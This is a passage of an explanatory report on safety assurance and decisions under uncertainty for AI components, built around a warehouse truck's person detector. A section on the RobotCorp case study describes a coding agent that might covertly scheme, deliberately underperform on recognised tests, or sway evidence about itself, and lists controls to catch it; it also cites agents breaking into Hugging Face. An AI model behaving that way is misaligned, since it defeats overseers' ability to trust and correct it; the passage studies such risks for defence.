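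Regulators already approve ordinary aircraft software without requiring developers to measure its failure rate. Developers follow a standard called DO-178C and show that they have met its objectives for requirements, reviews and tests. Accidents from coding faults have been rare.

The best argument, though, is that a test result can't be trusted if the process behind it was faulty. Suppose the truck's developers film 50 workers and divide the pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so that every worker appears in both. The detector scores 99 percent, partly because it has learned to recognise those 50 people, and more test pictures from the same films would give the same inflated score. A reviewer who checks how the team divided the data could find the mistake in an afternoon. A review could also reveal that nobody in the pictures wears a winter coat, which a summer trial would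 not show.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems, turns such checks into an argument. Its six stages cover the component's place in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and explain which claim it supports. For the truck, they would start from the hazard of it rolling towards someone. From this they might derive a requirement to detect a kneeling person at 4 metres, and then a requirement for enough pictures of kneeling people at that distance. A reviewer can then trace any set of pictures back to the hazard it addresses, which partly replaces the lost link between requirements and code.

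None of this shows how often the detector fails. Two teams could follow every step and produce one detector that fails in 1 encounter in 100 and another that fails in 1 in 1,000, and their process records might look the same. The precedent of ordinary software is also weaker than it seems, because good development practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, and the detector certainly makes mistakes.

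Supporters can reply that learning assurance includes measurement. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model may do on new inputs than it did in development. For example, if the detector misses 100 of 10,000 independent and representative test pictures, its developers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than about 1.2 percent of such pictures. This figure is useful, but it is the miss rate for single pictures rather than for encounters.

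A good process might also reduce the testing required. Under conservative Bayesian inference, engineers who are already confident that the failure rate is very low need to observe fewer encounters without a failure. But to base that confidence on the process, they would need to know how well detectors from similar processes had performed, and few industries have such a record for learned components. Process evidence is therefore most useful for deciding whether to believe the test results, and engineers still need those results to estimate the failure rate.

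### Splitting a requirement between channels

The scanner in the second role lets the detector fail a hundred times as often as it could alone. Standards have fixed rules for dividing a requirement in this way. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent aircraft functions both fail, the established guidance lets engineers develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. In principle, a learned component at level C could then work with a simple conventional guard at level A on a task whose complete failure would be catastrophic. ISO 26262 has similar rules for cars.

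EASA restricts this approach. Issue 02 allows no reduction in assurance level for items within an "AI/ML constituent", a model plus the parts that prepare its input and process its output. At the least, this stops developers from putting two learned models in one constituent and claiming that each needs less assurance because of the other.

All such splits assume that the channels fail independently. The truck's scanner has to stop the truck in 99 of 100 encounters where the detector has failed, and a 99 percent success rate over all encounters doesn't establish that. If the scanner catches only nine in ten of the people the detector misses, perhaps because many of them are leaning out of racks, the detector must fail in no more than 1 encounter in 10,000, and its trial grows from 3,000 encounters to 30,000. If dust from torn sacks blinds both sensors in 2 encounters in 100,000, the truck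 exceeds its limit however good the detector is. The engineers would have to remove the shared cause, for instance by making the truck stop whenever the scanner's window is dirty. IEC is adding requirements on common-cause failures to the third edition of IEC 61508.

The split between the detector and the scanner also has to stay in place after release. Suppose the scanner causes too many needless stops and a supervisor switches it off. The truck then relies on the detector alone to trigger braking. The engineers accepted the detector at 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, which could now lead to 20 collisions a year. The truck should therefore be unable to drive unless the scanner is on and working.

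## How should engineers choose between designs when the probabilities are unknown?

With a backup, engineers need less proof that an AI component is reliable, but the backup costs money and can slow the system down. Suppose the warehouse is considering three designs for its truck.

- **Design A** has no AI. A conventional scanner stops the truck for any object, and the truck drives slowly enough for the scanner to meet the collision limit by itself.
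- **Design B** uses the AI person detector and drives faster. The scanner stays on as a monitor, which can stop the truck when the detector misses someone.
- **Design C** uses the detector alone, which saves the price of the scanner and avoids its needless stops.

The engineers don't know whether the detector will be good or bad in use. A good one fails in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and a bad one in 1 of every 1,000. In design B, the scanner catches 99 of every 100 failures. The table gives each design's annual value in thousands of pounds, after all costs, including collisions.

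| Design | If the detector is good | If the detector is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A: scanner only | 40 | 40 |
| B: AI with a monitor | 60 | 30 |
| C: AI alone | 80 | −100 |

With a bad detector, B is worth less than A because the warehouse has paid for a part that adds little and the scanner is needed more often.

### Expected value

Let *p* now stand for the probability that the detector is good. A design's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities:

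A = 40

B = 60*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 30*p*

C = 80*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 180*p* − 100

At *p* = 0.9, A is worth 40, B 57 and C 62, so C is the best choice under this rule. A is best when *p* is below 0.333, B when it is between 0.333 and 0.867, and C when it is above 0.867.

The usual defence starts from a few conditions on sensible preferences. For example, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some measure of worth, which economists call utility. *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (2015) describes these foundations as simple and intuitive. Utility need not equal money. If a pound lost matters twice as much to the warehouse's operator as a pound gained, C is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 52, and B is the better choice.

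The same paper gives two limitations of the rule. One utility function often can't represent several decision makers, and people depart from the rule under deep uncertainty, when they don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Both apply to the truck. A manager and a worker who crosses its path may rate a collision very differently, and 0.9 is a judgement about a detector that nobody has yet seen in use. If the true figure is 0.85, B is the better choice. Buying more trucks wouldn't average out the risk, since they would all share one detector.

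### Rules that need no probability

Engineers who don't trust any value of *p* can compare worst cases. The maximin rule picks the design whose worst outcome is best, which is A, because 40 is better than 30 or −100. This guarantees a result of at least 40, however the detector turns out. But the rule doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is. Even if the detector were 99.9 percent certain to be good, maximin would still pick A, which would do almost 20 a year worse than B on average, to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of being 10 worse off.

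Minimax regret also accounts for missed opportunities. Regret is the difference between what a design delivers and what the best design would have delivered in the same circumstances. If the detector is good, C is the best design and delivers 80, so A's regret is 40. If the detector is bad, A is the best design and delivers 40, so C's regret is 140.

| Design | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Largest regret |
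|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 140 | 140 |

Engineers who follow this rule would choose B, the design with the lowest maximum regret. Managers may like the rule because it limits how badly they could be criticised afterwards for being too timid or too reckless.

Critics object that adding a design nobody would build can change which of the other designs the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes design D, which uses the AI alone at several times the speed and is worth 220 if the detector is good and −1,000 if it is bad. The largest regrets are now 180 for A, 160 for B, 140 for C and 1,040 for D. The rule switches from B to C, although neither design has changed.

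### A range of probabilities

Engineers often know something about *p* without knowing its exact value. For example, trials and experience with similar detectors might support a value between 0.7 and 0.95. Engineers can then calculate each design's lowest expected value over that range and pick the design for which it is highest. These lowest values, at *p* = 0.7, are 40 for A, 51 for B and 26 for C, so they would pick B.

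This rule lets the engineers use the evidence they have without claiming more precision than it supports. However, no design here gets worse as *p* rises, so the result depends entirely on the bottom of the range, and the rule gives the same answer as expected value with *p* set to 0.7. The engineers would pick A if they lowered the bottom of the range to 0.3, and C if they raised it to 0.88. They therefore need to justify that lower limit as carefully as they would a single estimate.

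### What it is worth to find out

Instead of arguing about *p*, the engineers could try to learn whether the detector is good. The value of information is how much better they can expect the decision to turn out if they learn a given fact first. If they knew for certain, they would pick C for a good detector and A for a bad one. At *p* = 0.9, that would be worth

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76.

Without the information, the engineers' best choice is C, with an expected value of 62, so perfect information is worth 14, or £14,000 for each year the truck runs. If only A and B were available, engineers with the information would pick B for a good detector and A for a bad one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. Without it they would pick B, which has an expected value of 57, so the information would be worth only 1.

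The safeguard in B makes the decision depend much less on what the engineers don't know. A bad detector costs the warehouse 180 a year with C but only 30 with B. When engineers can't resolve an uncertainty, they may therefore do better to spend money on a design that tolerates it than on more tests.

Real tests give imperfect information. Suppose a trial passes 95 percent of good detectors and 20 percent of bad ones. After a pass, the probability that the detector is good rises from 0.9 to 0.977, and the engineers pick C. After a fail, it drops to 0.36, and they pick B, which is then worth 40.8. Their choice is worth 71.5 on average over both results, so the trial is worth 9.5. With only A and B to choose from, the trial is worth nothing, because B is still slightly better than A even after a fail.

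*Methodology for the Conceptual Design of a Robust and Opportunistic System-of-Systems* (Talley, 2008) develops a measure for the value of reducing an uncertainty rather than removing it, and applies it to aircraft and fleet design. For the truck, perfect information isn't available anyway, because a trial long enough to show that the detector is good would take about eight years.

### How wrong the estimate may be

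The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis, in which people start from a best estimate and a result they need. They then calculate a design's robustness, which is how far the estimate could be wrong before the design might miss that result.

Say the estimate is *p* = 0.9 and the warehouse needs an expected value of at least 45. A can't reach that. B reaches it whenever *p* is at least 0.5, so its robustness is 0.4. C needs *p* to be at least 0.806, so its robustness is 0.094. B therefore tolerates an error in the estimate about four times as large as C does.

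The ranking depends on the requirement. B is more robust than C for requirements below 56 and less robust for those above. If the warehouse needs 60, B falls short even if the estimate is correct, while C can tolerate an error of 0.011. A manager can use the calculation to see how much a more ambitious target reduces the tolerance for error.

The method also has a measure for good surprises. C could reach an expected value of 70 if *p* were only 0.044 higher than the estimate, whereas B can never reach it. Talley looks for designs that are "robust and opportunistic". She uses info-gap alongside probability theory and other methods, and chooses among these methods partly by how much engineers know about each quantity.

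A robustness of 0.4 doesn't measure how likely an error of that size is. The main criticism of the analysis is that it also depends on its starting estimate. If the estimate were 0.6 instead of 0.9, C would have no robustness for a requirement of 45. Robustness measured from 0.9 is of little use unless the engineers have a good reason to start there.

### Looking for the conditions in which a design fails

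Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, does not need a best estimate. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes how analysts propose a strategy, find groups of possible futures in which it does badly, and weigh the cost of protecting against them. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out a cycle in which they can then revise the strategy and repeat the analysis until the decision makers settle on one.

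The truck's engineers could do a small version by hand. Suppose they are also unsure how many needless stops the scanner will cause in design B, and think these could cost from 0 to 30 a year beyond the figures in the first table. They try six values of *p*, from 0.5 to 1, and seven values of the extra cost, in steps of 5, which makes 42 futures. Their goal is an expected value of at least 40, which A would deliver anyway.

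B meets the goal in 19 of the 42 futures. It always succeeds when the extra stops cost 5 or less, and never when they cost 25 or more. Between those values, the detector's quality also matters. B's success depends at least as much on the cost of these needless stops as on the detector, which the engineers had been arguing about.

The engineers could respond by making the truck slow down earlier, so that the scanner triggers less often. If this costs 3 a year and halves the extra cost of stops, B meets the goal in 26 futures. However, B now misses the goal in one future where it previously met it, with a poor detector and few extra stops, so the manager has to judge whether the protection is worth the cost.

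Counting futures can mislead. C meets the goal in 21 of the 42, slightly more than the original B, but this doesn't mean C is more likely to succeed, because the count depends on which values the engineers chose to try. If they had started at *p* = 0.8 instead of 0.5, C would have met the goal in every future. The method is better for finding what a decision depends on than for ranking designs by a score.

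Larger studies use computers for the same search. Lempert (2016) presents a water-planning study that tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures of performance and hundreds of possible actions. Many of the strategies were adaptive, meaning that managers act, monitor the results and respond. *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* combines the approach with a search over several objectives, so that people can see the trade-offs before they agree on how to weight the objectives. The truck's engineers could likewise report collisions separately from pallets moved, and leave the manager and the workers to discuss how much change in one would justify a change in the other.

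### NASA's risk-informed decisions

NASA's agency-wide directive *NPR 8000.4C* makes risk-informed decision making one of the agency's two risk management processes. In *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) divide this process into three parts. A team first identifies the possible designs and the measures that matter, such as payload, cost and the probability of losing the crew. Some measures have an imposed constraint, a limit that every feasible design must meet. Analysts then estimate a probability distribution for each measure of each design. Finally, the decision maker compares the designs, picks one and accepts its risk.

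To make the comparison fair, the decision maker sets a risk tolerance, or acceptable chance of missing a target, for each measure. Each design's target is the performance it can reach at that level of risk. In its 2010 handbook, NASA called these targets "performance commitments". Suppose the tolerance for pallets is 20 percent. If A has an 80 percent chance of moving at least 220 pallets a day and B an 80 percent chance of moving at least 300, their targets are 220 and 300. Both designs are equally likely to miss their targets, so the engineers can compare the targets directly.

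When there are several measures, the team sets their targets in order, basing each target only on the outcomes that meet the earlier ones. If the team accepts a 20 percent chance of missing the pallet target, and then a 10 percent chance of missing the cost target among the remaining outcomes, every design has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent chance of meeting both its targets.

A tolerance limits how often a design may miss its target, but not by how much. At *p* = 0.9 and a tolerance of 5 percent, the highest targets for worth that the designs can meet are 40 for A, 30 for B and −100 for C, so A looks best. With a tolerance of 15 percent, they are 40, 60 and 80, so C looks best, although it still has a 10 percent chance of losing 100. B is never best at any tolerance. A constraint on collisions would address the most serious part of this problem, because it would apply whatever the target for worth.

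Sometimes a design can't meet a constraint within the chosen risk tolerance. Dezfuli and colleagues let the decision maker drop the design, accept more risk or try to renegotiate the constraint. If the constraint protects people, the last two options expose those people to more risk, and they should have a say in the decision.

The handbook also recommends comparing uncertain designs by the difference between them as well as by the range for each. Suppose a better lamp always adds 2 to the worth of design B, which is 30 or 60 without the lamp and 32 or 62 with it. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the lamp is an improvement in every case. Engineers should also stop analysing once the remaining uncertainty no longer prevents a robust decision. The truck's engineers have probably reached that point in choosing between A and B, since perfect information about the detector is worth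 only 1.

### A drone with uncertain parts

The choices so far were between three complete designs, but engineers often have to choose many parts that depend on each other. A drone with a heavier battery needs more lift, which takes more power and may require an even heavier battery. In co-design, engineers describe each part by what it provides and what it needs, connect these descriptions, and search for combinations that work.

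In *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design*, Huang and Zardini (2026) add probability distributions to this method. Their example is a delivery drone with a choice of three actuators, which provide the lift, and eight types of battery. They look for the lowest lifetime cost at each payload.

An older form of the method handles uncertainty with ranges. Huang and Zardini vary the parts' specifications by 5 percent in each direction and solve the problem once with optimistic values and once with pessimistic ones. The two solutions may use different parts. At a payload of 2.5 kilograms, for instance, the best combination under optimistic values may be unable to do the job under pessimistic ones. The range therefore shows what a designer could achieve by choosing after seeing how the parts turn out. For the truck, the same calculation would give 80 from design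 C if the detector is good and 40 from design A if it is bad, but no single design delivers both.

Ranges can also be much too cautious about probability. The drone model has 30 uncertain specifications, each with a 90 percent chance of lying within its range. If they are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2 percent. The method can't guarantee a higher probability than this that the lowest cost will fall within its calculated range. In simulation, more than 90 percent of the lowest costs did. This is partly because most of the 30 specifications describe actuators and batteries that any one drone doesn't use.

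Huang and Zardini then compare three procedures: choosing both the actuator and the battery before measuring anything, choosing the actuator and measuring it before choosing the battery, and measuring everything before choosing either. Measuring more before choosing substantially lowered the expected cost at some payloads, especially near the drone's payload limit. But it did not always lower the highest costs, and it raised some of them.

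One likely reason is that the simulated designer picks the combination most likely to be cheapest. Huang and Zardini use this rule as a simple approximation to minimising expected cost, but it ignores how expensive the choice will be when it isn't the cheapest. The rule would work badly for the truck. At *p* = 0.6, C is the design most likely to be best, but its expected value is only 8, compared with 48 for B. The rule would never pick B, because B isn't the best design in either case.

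The drone's sensor and perception software are fixed, so the example doesn't involve choosing an AI component. Engineers could add that choice, but they would have to supply a probability distribution for the component's performance. Huang and Zardini suggest getting this from benchmark tests, but those tests may not resemble real use. Their framework also treats aleatory and epistemic uncertainty alike. The difference matters for a fleet because variation in battery capacity partly averages out across drones, but a shared detector fault does not.

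### Harm to people

All these calculations put collisions on the same scale as pallets and equipment, which many people reject. A bad detector causes 19.8 more collisions a year and makes C worth £180,000 less, so if collisions account for the whole difference, the table prices each one at about £9,100. That price is easy to overlook, and nobody asked the workers whether they agreed. At *p* = 0.9, C averages 2.18 collisions a year and B averages 0.02, so C would lose its lead over B if each collision cost about £2,300 more.

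A higher price wouldn't fully answer the objection, because the savings go to the warehouse and not to the workers who get injured. The usual reply is to set a safety limit first and compare value only among the designs that meet it, as NASA does with imposed constraints. The warehouse's limit is one collision per 100,000 encounters. Averaged over good and bad detectors, C has about 11 collisions per 100,000 encounters, so the engineers rule it out however much it might earn. B has about 0.1, which is within the limit. Of the two remaining designs, B has the higher expected value, at 57 against 40.

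A limit still allows some harm, in this case one collision every five years. But it requires the people responsible to state how much harm they accept and defend it openly, before anyone knows which design the limit favours. Collisions below the limit should still count, since otherwise the engineers would have no reason to prefer a design that causes far fewer than the limit allows.

The limit also changes the value of information. If the engineers knew for certain that the detector was good, C would be acceptable, so perfect information would now be worth 76 − 57 = 19 instead of 14. The imperfect trial would be worth nothing, because even after a pass C would average about three collisions in 100,000 encounters, so the engineers would build B whatever the result. They might still run the trial to meet other release requirements.

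### Guessed numbers

The other common complaint is that the numbers are guesses, and that calculating with them only makes them look scientific. Engineers can respond with a sensitivity analysis, changing the numbers to see when the decision changes. The following table starts from *p* = 0.9 and changes one number at a time.

| Number | Value used | B overtakes C if it is | A overtakes B if it is |
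|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the detector is good | 0.9 | below 0.867 | below 0.333 |
| Worth of A | 40 | no effect | above 57 |
| Worth of B, good detector | 60 | above 65.6 | below 41.1 |
| Worth of B, bad detector | 30 | above 80 | below −140 |
| Worth of C, good detector | 80 | below 74.4 | no effect |
| Worth of C, bad detector | −100 | below −150 | no effect |

Small errors can reverse the preference for C over B. A drop of 0.034 in *p* is enough, and so is a 7 percent drop in what C earns with a good detector. Even smaller drops can reverse it in combination. C stays ahead if *p* is 0.88 or if C earns 77 instead of 80, but B wins if both are true. The preference for B over A holds under much larger errors. Two people who put *p* at 0.5 and 0.85 disagree strongly about the detector, but both should choose B, so they don't need to resolve that disagreement first.

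Sensitivity analysis covers only the numbers in the model. Dezfuli and colleagues recommend adding a margin for unidentified or underestimated risks. They write that for a very complex and novel design, such risks may be up to four times as large as the known ones, so a calculated 1 percent chance of losing the crew might really be 5 percent. If the truck's engineers scaled up the chance of a bad detector in the same way, it would rise from 10 to 50 percent. B would then be worth 45, A 40 and C −10.

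That margin allows for uncertainty about the detector, but B also relies on the scanner catching 99 of every 100 people the detector misses. If the scanner caught only 90, B would average about 1.1 collisions in 100,000 encounters, just over the warehouse's limit, and only A would remain acceptable. The engineers therefore have more to gain from testing the scanner on the people the detector misses than from refining their estimate of *p*.

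## When is there enough evidence to go ahead, and when must the decision be reopened?

If the scanner catches 99 of every 100 people the detector misses, design B meets the warehouse's collision limit and is worth more than design A. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough to let the truck drive among people. Engineers often set out such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument for a claim about safety or some other property. Waymo's safety cases are an example.

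### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts from one exact claim. For the truck, it could be that over the next year, in this warehouse, a truck with version 12 of the detector will hit at most one unnoticed person per 100,000 encounters. The engineers then split this into claims that they can support directly:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. | 2,995 staged encounters without a failure |
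| The scanner stops the truck in at least 99 of 100 encounters where the detector fails. | 299 staged encounters with people the detector misses, all ending in a stop |
| The truck cannot drive unless the scanner works. | Tests with the scanner unplugged, covered and switched off |
| The warehouse stays within the operating domain. | A survey of the site and rules for people who work there |

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method for building such cases that allows only five kinds of step in the argument. One is decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, as in the table. Another is substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as replacing a claim about real encounters with one about staged encounters. Each step needs a side-claim that explains why it is valid. For this substitution, the engineers would have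 to show that the trial participants dress, move and kneel like the people the truck will meet.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which leave open whether it is true. If neither sensor detects two people who lean out of a rack, that rebuts the claim about the scanner. If everyone in the trial wore summer clothes, that undercuts the claim about the detector, which may or may not be true in winter. The engineers could run more trials with people wearing coats, or narrow the top claim so that it expires at the end of September.

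Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a claim only if it is indefeasible, meaning that the engineers have searched systematically for defeaters and are confident that no further one would change the decision. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), no single measurement can express confidence in a case, so reviewers should consider the support for the claims, the search for defeaters, and the doubts that remain. A rough calculation can still show how small doubts add up. If the engineers have 3 percent doubt about each of the truck's four claims, their doubt about the top claim could be as high as 12 percent.

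Some doubts remain however carefully the engineers work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes contextual doubt, which comes from conditions outside the developer's control, and mentions monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage it. The fourth claim about the truck needs such monitoring, because a survey in June can't establish how the warehouse will look in December.

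### The RobotCorp trial

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share workspaces with people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. The company already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so its safety team considers only the new risks. The agent could make mistakes, or it could scheme, that is, covertly pursue an aim that conflicts with the company's. Financial losses from the agent's code must stay below $10 million, and the risk of physical harm must be very low.

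Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5. It rested on tests of whether the model had the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm. The team hoped to reuse this case as one part of its own, but found three obstacles:

- The case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. A customer gets the model without that oversight.
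- Its threshold was "severe harm", which earlier reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. That is 100 times RobotCorp's limit, and a model that can't cause a billion-dollar loss might still cause one of $10 million.
- It had unresolved defeaters. For example, a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it.

The team first narrowed the agent's use from the whole company to writing product code. It then widened the system it was assessing to include the review of the agent's code and the robots' physical safeguards, which gave it more places to stop a harmful change. Its top claim was that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months was less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. The team divided this limit into 1 in 20,000 for human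 malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, and developed only the argument about scheming in detail.

The team assumed that the agent could write code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knew the review process, and could spread a harmful change over many small ones. It therefore specified controls that don't depend on a reviewer outwitting the agent:

1. A gate blocks any code that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement or change request.
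2. Several different tools check the code in an environment that the agent can't alter.
3. A further check examines all the agent's contributions together.
4. Two people review each safety-relevant change, and don't see the agent's explanation at first.
5. If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and removes its recent code from every build.

The last control makes a large difference when an agent can try repeatedly. Suppose the other controls have an independent 99 percent chance of catching each harmful change, and the agent attempts 100. If the agent stays in service after each catch, the chance that at least one change gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the first catch immediately ends its work, the chance is 1 percent, because a harmful change can get through only if the first attempt does.

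Code is harder to remove once it is in robots that customers already use. The company would then have to audit and perhaps recall the robots, and rely on physical limits that software can't override. The team also considered that the agent might influence the evidence about itself, since coding agents write tests and describe their own changes. The team therefore gives the agent's tests and descriptions no weight in its case unless someone confirms them independently.

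The team listed 18 defeaters, most of them still open. One was that nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. A comparison with British guidance on human insiders revealed other gaps, such as the possibility that the agent influences employees or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

The evidence for the new controls did not exist yet, so the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and the evidence. The head of product development would make this decision at a project review, and deployment would be a later decision. The change is sensible because the company can stop an investment without anyone getting hurt. But the team never compared the cost of the controls with the gain in productivity, so its work doesn't settle even the investment decision.

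### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Barrett and colleagues mainly asked whether the person who approves a system understands the argument for it. They worried that teams under time pressure, or with AI to help them write, can produce a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through. They designed tests for the decision-maker, such as finding errors that an expert has planted in the case, or predicting which claims would weaken if the number of human overseers halved.

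The team didn't run these tests, but preparing for them revealed gaps in their understanding. The member who considered the decision itself recorded having no idea where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from or what a delay would cost, although the decision depended on both.

In the trial, which used an invented firm, a team of four worked for 12 weeks with a research leader and the method's developer. The team had no real evidence from the new controls, did not analyse the residual doubt, and did not compare the method with an ordinary safety review. The trial illustrates well how a search for defeaters can change both a design and a decision, but it gives no evidence that the resulting system would be safe or that another method would have missed the same problems.

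Its finding about suppliers depends less on the invented details, because any customer who buys a model without the supplier's oversight has the same problem. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers provide a safety case for the model as a component, including its conditions of use, known failure modes, and test results for an identified version. Suppliers of safety-related parts for cars, railways and industrial machines already provide similar documents. Barrett and colleagues expect claims that a model is unable to do harm to fail for the most capable models, although such claims would be the easiest for customers to reuse. They cite how stealthily OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

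### The cost of waiting

Gathering more evidence takes time, and people may get hurt while they wait for a safer system. Suppose the warehouse now uses trucks with human drivers, who hit someone in 1 encounter in 10,000, or twice a year. Design B averages 0.02 collisions a year. If that estimate is right, keeping the human drivers during a one-month trial of B would lead to about a sixth of an extra collision on average, and keeping them during an eight-year trial would lead to about 16.

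Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument for driverless cars in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how they compared allowing wide use when the cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing use earlier saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions they tried, and over 30 years in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their estimate that the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

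Most of that benefit must come from improvement after release. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites more than 35,000 road deaths in the United States in 2015. At that rate, about 1,050,000 people would die over 30 years. Even if driverless cars did all the driving from the first day, being 10 percent safer would save only 105,000 of them. To save several hundred thousand, the cars must become much safer, and using them must speed up that improvement. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that releasing even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall, if developers used the experience to improve them quickly.

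Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that nobody can tell at release whether a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver. Human drivers in the United States had about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies had then driven perhaps one to three million miles each. The objection is now weaker for Waymo, whose record shows far fewer injury crashes, but it still applies to deaths and to any company that is just starting.

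Average figures can also lead engineers to credit the wrong part of the car. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that have 10 percent fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software could still make these cars more dangerous than cars with a human driver and the same braking system. The truck's engineers could make this mistake by crediting the detector when the scanner prevented a collision.

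Koopman and Widen's objection about who bears the risk would remain even with perfect measurements. Suppose a driverless truck halves collisions in a warehouse from two a year to one, but everyone it hits is kneeling. If 2 percent of the truck's 20,000 encounters with people each year involve someone kneeling, that is 400 encounters. The risk to a kneeling person rises from 1 in 10,000 per encounter to 1 in 400, 25 times as high, although the warehouse as a whole is safer. Early release can similarly put people at risk now, mainly for the benefit of people later. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report that says no group of road users should face more harm than before, even if the total falls.

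A newer argument for deploying driverless cars quickly compares them with medical treatments. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who points out that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The comparison supports expanding a service that already has a strong record. It gives less support to a company without one, because medical trials have a control group and patients who agreed to take part, while pedestrians near a new driverless car haven't agreed to be part of a test.

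Kalra and Groves compare policies for cars whose safety is known, while Koopman and Widen mostly ask how anyone would know whether a car is safe, so both can be right. If the cars are already safer than human drivers, waiting until they are nearly perfect leads to avoidable deaths, but that is a poor reason to release a car before there is good evidence that it is safer. For Koopman (2023), the main ethical issue with these vehicles is who decides when to release them, and on what basis. He wants developers to publish a safety prediction in advance and to include the concerns of those affected. For the truck, that would mean asking the people who kneel in the aisles about their concerns before the trucks arrive.

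### Staged release

Engineers can often use a staged release instead of choosing between immediate release and a long wait. They limit how many people the system can affect, decide beforehand what would make them stop, and make sure they can return to the previous arrangement. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar approach for very uncertain situations, in which people can foresee only their next step and need to be able to recover if it proves wrong.

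The truck's engineers could release one truck of design B for 5,000 encounters, which takes about three months. The scanner stops the truck for most people the detector misses, so the engineers can count these stops as detector failures without anyone being hurt. A good detector fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters and a bad one in 1 of 1,000, so over the trial they would expect 0.05 failures from a good detector and 5 from a bad one. They might decide to go back to design A after two failures.

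| | Good detector | Bad detector |
|---|---|---|
| Expected detector failures in 5,000 encounters | 0.05 | 5 |
| Chance of at least two failures, which ends the release | 0.1 percent | 96 percent |
| Expected collisions with the scanner | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Expected collisions without the scanner | 0.05 | 5 |

If the engineers were 90 percent sure beforehand that the detector was good, passing this stage would leave less than a 0.5 percent chance that it is bad. Design C could provide the same information, but if the detector were bad, getting that information would injure people.

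The team must set the rule for stopping before the release. Otherwise, someone can explain away each failure, for example by attributing it to a person's unusual hat or a new lamp. Repeating a failed stage with the same detector is also a mistake, because a bad detector with a 4 percent chance of passing once has a 19 percent chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

The count leaves out anyone neither sensor detects, so the engineers also need reports of near misses from people in the aisles. It also leaves out later seasons, so after a summer release they should watch the truck closely again when people start wearing coats.

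Switching back to scanner-only mode takes preparation, because that mode must still work and the warehouse has to be able to move its pallets at the lower speed. If the warehouse has already promised customers faster deliveries, the manager will be reluctant to switch back even when the rule requires it. The engineers could therefore have the truck return to scanner-only mode automatically after the second failure.

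### When a small start is not safe enough

A staged release works only if the early failures are tolerable and visible. A small first stage reveals little about rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 encounters has only a 5 percent chance of appearing in the first 5,000. For the truck, such a failure might injure one person. If a failure could release poison gas over a city, the engineers would need to make the release physically impossible, or have independent safeguards that make it extremely unlikely, before the first use.

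Another problem is that faulty code RobotCorp's agent writes today might not injure anyone for years, so three months without an incident would be weak evidence that the code is safe. The company could limit the number of robots that receive the code, but it would still have to wait years for the results or search for faults in other ways.

When many machines run the same software, a single fault can also cause failures across many of them. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. If a warehouse company updates all 500 of its trucks at once, it has skipped the small first stage, even if it released the original version carefully.

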